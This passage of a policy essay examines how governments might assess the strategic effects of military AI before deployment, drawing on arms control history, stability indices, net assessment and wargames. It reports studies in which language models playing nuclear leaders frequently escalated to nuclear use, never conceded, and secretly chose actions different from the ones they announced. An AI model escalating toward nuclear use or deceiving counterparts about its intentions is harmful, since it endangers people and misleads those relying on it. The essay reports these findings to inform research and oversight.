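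Strategic effects also depend on who uses a model and for what. The same model might help a hospital read scans and a navy search for submarines, so a single score for how likely it is to cause escalation would be misleading. But companies also decide how to deploy a model, and they could assess its strategic effects at that point. Anthropic did something like this when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Under its framework, Google already considers the size of a release when judging risk.

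A rival may react to the existence of a capability even if its deployment is limited. When Astra was announced to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, governments learned that such a model existed, whether or not they had access to it. Publishing an evaluation result can therefore have a strategic effect of its own.

An AI company may also be the wrong body to judge how a foreign government will behave. It normally lacks secret intelligence about that government's forces and plans, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its product is safe. It would also be strange for a private company to decide alone which military advantages its country should give up. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide whether AI developers' safety arguments are good enough. But it wants its own external reviewers to be experts in dangerous AI capabilities and misleading evaluations, and does not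 mention expertise in deterrence.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that belong to different organisations. Some failures arise between organisations and can't be controlled by any one of them, so the study identifies who can act on each risk. For effects on rival states, that would usually be a government. Governments have better intelligence than companies, but they are not neutral judges either. Nixon, for example, deployed MIRVs despite his own advisers' warnings.

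Companies could still help a government's analysis by measuring what a rival would care about. For a model that helps plan military operations, they might measure how much it shortens the time between a decision to attack and the first strike. A government could then estimate how much warning its rival would lose and how the rival might respond.

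## Ways to test for strategic effects before deployment

From 1975 to 1994, US law required officials who asked Congress to fund a nuclear weapon to explain how it would affect arms control. The requirement came too late for MIRVs, which officials had predicted would endanger America's own missiles. The law mostly failed, for reasons that also matter for any similar requirement for AI. Analysts have also tried a stability index, net assessment and wargames, and researchers now run simulated nuclear crises with language models as the players.

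### Arms control impact statements

The law covered all nuclear weapons programmes, other military programmes that cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year, and anything else that the National Security Council thought would significantly affect arms control. Each funding request had to include "a complete statement" of the programme's impact on arms control policy and negotiations. In 1978 Congress extended the law to "technology with potential military application", according to the U.S. Code. That wording would probably have covered a government project to build advanced AI.

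From the start, the Pentagon opposed requiring arms control impact statements. According to officials in a document now in the Ford Library, it objected that the statements would be burdensome and would help private citizens challenge sensitive policies in court. Cannon (1975), in *Enrolled Bill S. 1517*, told President Ford that his advisers disagreed about the requirement. Ford signed the bill, which barred courts from enforcing the requirement.

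Staats (1977), in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, examined the first two years of these statements for the General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress. In the first year, the Pentagon and the agency that built nuclear warheads drafted the statements, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commented on them, and the National Security Council settled disagreements. All four agreed to consider a programme's effect on negotiations and whether it fitted existing policy and treaties. The arms control agency also wrote a longer list of questions, such as whether a weapon would improve warning or make a crisis more stable. These questions come closest to addressing strategic effects, but the agency never formally adopted them.

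Staats reprinted one statement from January 1977 on a nuclear cruise missile that bombers would carry. The statement argued that the missile would add little to either side's ability to strike first, because bombers fly too slowly for an attacker to count on surprise. It admitted that verifying limits on the missile would be "a difficult problem". It also said the missile would help bombers get past improving Soviet air defences, but did not discuss how the Soviet Union might respond.

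Congress received the first 16 statements in August 1976, although about 70 programmes may have needed one. It had already authorised the year's defence budget by then. Most of the statements were only a paragraph long and focused on the programmes' benefits. The next year the government sent 26 statements and a list of 76 other programmes that it said had no obvious impact. That list included a flying command post for national leaders and research on missile re-entry systems. Congress's researchers thought that about half of the 76 needed a statement.

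Officials who wanted money for a weapon had little reason to write the case against it. One of them complained to the GAO that "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot". But a more independent author might not have helped much. Staats compared ten of the arms control agency's internal analyses with the final statements and found that the internal versions were longer but only occasionally more critical. The agency also depended on the Pentagon for information, and the new process made the Pentagon more guarded. The Pentagon sometimes let the agency's analysts read, but not keep, documents it would previously have given them, and it did not always let them take notes.

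Congress abolished the requirement in April 1994. In *Un-Repeal*, Koplow calls the process a "conspicuous failure" that took enormous effort and hardly ever changed a decision. He still wants to revive the requirement in a modified form, because the environmental impact statements on which Congress modelled it became routine. One likely reason for the difference is that citizens can sue over a poor environmental statement. The Pentagon had feared lawsuits of this kind.

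### The first-strike stability index

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler proposed a more mathematical method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. An analyst starts with each side's weapons, their accuracy and how well they would survive an attack, then calculates what a war would cost each side if it struck first (*F*) and if it waited and was struck (*S*). Analysts usually write the index as

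(*F*<sub>A</sub> / *S*<sub>A</sub>) × (*F*<sub>B</sub> / *S*<sub>B</sub>)

A value of 1 means neither side gains by going first, while a value near 0 means waiting would be far worse than striking.

The table below applies the formula to the earlier example of missiles with ten warheads each, in which an attacker aims two warheads at every silo and 4% of the silos survive. The two sides have identical forces. Suppose that *w* warheads destroy a share of the target country equal to 1 − *e*<sup>−*w*/500</sup>, and that the index counts only this damage. Fuller versions also count the damage that a side fails to inflict on its enemy.

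| Forces on each side | Warheads that hit the side striking first | Warheads that hit the side that waits | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 missiles in silos | 400 | 8,000 | 0.30 |
| 500 missiles in silos | 200 | 4,000 | 0.11 |
| 500 missiles in silos, plus 1,000 warheads on submarines | 1,200 | 5,000 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 missiles in silos, plus defences that stop 300 warheads | 100 | 7,700 | 0.03 |

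Halving the number of missiles makes a first strike more attractive, because fewer would survive for retaliation. Adding 1,000 submarine warheads to the smaller force makes a first strike less attractive than it was before the cut, because most of the surviving warheads are then at sea. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) reached a similar conclusion about real forces. It found no undue instability between the superpowers, but warned that reductions could create instability unless both sides also based their weapons more safely.

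Missile defences have the worst effect in the table because they work better against the few warheads that survive a first strike than against a full attack. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) also found that nationwide defences generally eroded stability, although they considered stability robust at the time.

The index could be useful for assessing AI that finds missiles or submarines, since an analyst can vary the share of weapons that survive and see how much the index changes. But a low value does not mean that war is likely. In the first row, the side that strikes first still loses 55% of its country, which would tempt few leaders. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) instead tried to model how leaders would reason.

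The index also takes both sides' forces as given, so an analyst who wants to know the effect of a new system has to guess how the rival will respond and then recalculate with the new forces.

### Net assessment

Net assessment is meant to inform that guess. The Pentagon created its Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to study the long military competition with the Soviet Union. According to Krepinevich, a defence analyst who once worked there, the office compared the two sides' current positions, the trends, and each side's advantages and weaknesses. It also looked for future problems and opportunities. The office, which Andrew Marshall ran for more than four decades, reported directly to the secretary of defence.

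For an AI system that tracks launchers, a net assessor would ask how many launchers the rival has, what it is already building, and how many launchers the rival's officers think would survive an attack. The assessor would then write a judgement rather than assign a score. Most of the office's studies were secret, and The New York Times (2025) quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen as saying that some went to only "one or two consumers".

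Supporters credit the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. CNAS (2025) notes that it had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. This is an impressive record for the money, but outsiders cannot tell how many of its secret forecasts were wrong. The office also took on risky research that others avoided, so some of its work had no visible results.

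On 13 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and related contracts cancelled, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said Hegseth intended to rebuild the office around the department's priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). The Pentagon has since restored it with a smaller budget. The closure came as the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI and questions about how rivals would react were becoming more important.

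### Wargames with people

A wargame asks people to make the decisions that leaders or officers would face. The organisers write a scenario, give each team its forces and information, and record what the players choose and why. If they assign teams at random and change only one feature, as Lin-Greenberg did when he replaced a crewed aircraft with a drone, they can estimate that feature's effect.

Wargames are good at revealing responses the organisers had not thought of, but much worse at showing how likely a response is. The players usually know that nobody will die, and those playing the rival often come from the country paying for the game.

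Most games are also too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose 20% of teams would normally adopt launch on warning, and 50% would if their opponent had a new tracking system. Researchers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With five players per team, that is 400 people, most of whom should know something about nuclear strategy.

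### Language models as players

Language models are much cheaper to use than human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and secretly chose its real one, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the choice was told this was an accident.

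| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the simulated accidents in his main text, but describes them as the model's own choices in some footnotes. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

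Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits the concern that leaders with little time will take greater risks. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests many more situations, each with a single question. It contains 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. It varies the country that has to decide and adds sentences about threats to that country's survival, which turns the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses.

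In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. On average, the models recommended threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

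The answers also matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A developer who ran each prompt once could therefore get a misleading result.

Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more readily than those in the benchmark, partly because a game gives a model many chances to do so. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, it would do so at least once in about 27% of games of average length. That is still well below Payne's figures, so the scenarios, the rules or the pressure of a continuing contest must also have mattered. Neither study can show which models behave more like real leaders.

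Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their results. They and Payne cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models and national security experts played the same US-China wargame, which had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that the models can be. Language models are also trained on Schelling's work and the history of the Cold War, so a game in which they behave as his theory predicts is not independent evidence for the theory.

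### Testing how a rival responds

Both studies mainly test what a model would do if somebody put it in charge or asked for its advice. This is important to know before a government uses one in a crisis. But a model could give cautious advice every time and still alarm a rival because of what it can do for its owner. The studies therefore leave open how a rival would change its behaviour in response to the model, a response that the fixed-behaviour assumption rules out.

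Researchers could test a new capability's strategic effects by running wargames that vary what the rival's players know about it and observing what those players do. Suppose country A might have an AI system that finds country B's mobile missile launchers. Each game would use one of four versions of this scenario, chosen at random.

| | B hears nothing | B hears that A has the system |
|---|---|---|
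| **A does not have it** | Baseline | Effect of a false belief |
| **A has it** | Effect of a secret system | Effect of a known system |

The game should start with several years of peace, because that is when countries build weapons and change their plans. B's players would divide a budget among decoys, submarines, warning radars and other programmes. They would also decide how ready to keep their missiles, and could offer to negotiate. Then a crisis would begin, with some ambiguous warnings of an attack.

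If B adopted launch on warning in 10% of the games in which it heard nothing about A's system and 40% of those in which it heard about it, the news would account for the difference of 30 percentage points. Games in which B wrongly believes the system exists are useful because B cannot test A's system for itself. If B reacted just as strongly in those games, A could reduce the danger more by changing what it announced than by changing what it built.

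Payne published his code, so researchers could adapt his simulation and run thousands of games with language models. They could then have people who have studied the rival country play the versions that produced the most worrying results. If these people responded differently from the models, the researchers should trust the models' results less.

Researchers could also give players a disguised account of what American and Soviet officials knew about MIRVs in 1969 and see whether they predict what happened next. This would work better with human players than with language models, which would probably recognise the case.

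### Directive 3000.09 and intended function

The Pentagon already has a policy for reviewing autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and is unlikely to attack something its operators did not intend. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use.

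The directive requires testers to consider opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, such as jamming a drone's signals, to find out whether the weapon would still work. A group of drones that could find and destroy missile launchers despite jamming and decoys would do well in such a test, but the same result could persuade the launchers' owner to adopt launch on warning. Because the directive checks only whether a weapon works as intended, a strategic assessment would have to supplement it.

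Even this kind of testing has weakened. GAO (2026) found that large staff cuts had left the Pentagon's testing office less able to oversee tests of whether weapons work as they should. Some of the remaining staff had too much work or lacked the expertise for particular programmes. In August the Pentagon also ended the office's public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The office could hardly take on the harder job of predicting how other countries will react.

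### A strategic assessment of launcher tracking

The outline below shows how a government might assess country A's tracking system before deploying it. All the numbers are invented.

The assessors would first list who might respond. Country B, which has 40 mobile launchers and no missile submarines, has the most reason to respond. A larger power with submarines might do little at first but worry about what A would learn to track next. A neighbour of B might become bolder if it expected A to disarm B in a war. The list should also include A's own leaders, who could become overconfident.

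The next step is to work out what B would see. B could not inspect the model, but it might notice contracts, budget requests, satellite launches, military exercises or a published evaluation. It would know roughly what the system was for but very little about how well it worked. B might plan for the worst figure it found believable, as the Soviet Union did with the Pershing II's range.

Then the assessors would look for B's best response. Suppose A could destroy half of B's launchers today and 90% of them with the system. B would expect to keep only 4 launchers after an attack, and it thinks it needs 10 to deter an attack. A has enough weapons to attack 100 targets.

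| B's response | Time needed | Launchers that survive or fire in time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 4 | B doubts that it can retaliate |
| Adopt launch on warning | Weeks, if B has radars | Up to 40 | A false alarm starts a war |
| Deploy 160 decoys | 1 year | 22 | A learns to recognise the decoys |
| Build 60 more launchers | 5 years | 10 | An arms race |

With decoys, A would face 200 apparent targets and could attack only half of them, so it would destroy about 45% of the launchers. B might prefer decoys to launch on warning if it had a year to prepare. If A revealed a working system without notice, B's only adequate response within weeks would be the most dangerous one. A could therefore make its system safer by deploying it slowly, or by offering to limit its use while B prepared.

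The assessors would not need a precise forecast to reach a decision. In the earlier table on this kind of system, A's expected loss was 0.10 a year without it, 0.06 with it if B did not react, and 0.30 if B adopted launch on warning. If those are the only two possible reactions and *q* is the chance of launch on warning, A's expected loss with the system is

0.06 + 0.24*q*

This is greater than 0.10 when *q* is above one sixth, or about 17%. The assessors would only have to judge whether launch on warning was more likely than that. If estimates from experts and wargames ranged from 30% to 60%, A would have a strong reason to change its plans despite the experts' wide disagreement.

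The assessment should also list the signs that would show whether it was right. Warning signs would include launchers leaving their bases more often, warheads moving closer to missiles, exercises in rapid firing, and orders that let local commanders launch. Purchases of decoys or an offer to negotiate would be more reassuring. Analysts should record all of these for a year or two before any announcement of the system, so that they can tell B's response to it from what B had already planned.

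The developer should measure how many launchers the system finds and how quickly, since it knows the model best. Intelligence agencies would supply what they know about B, and a separate team should play B and argue for the response that would hurt A most. An office like the Office of Net Assessment is well suited to combine this work and sign the result, because it does not own the programme. Congress would need the assessment before it votes on the money; the first impact statements came too late for that. A would need it before announcing the system, because B might start to respond that day.
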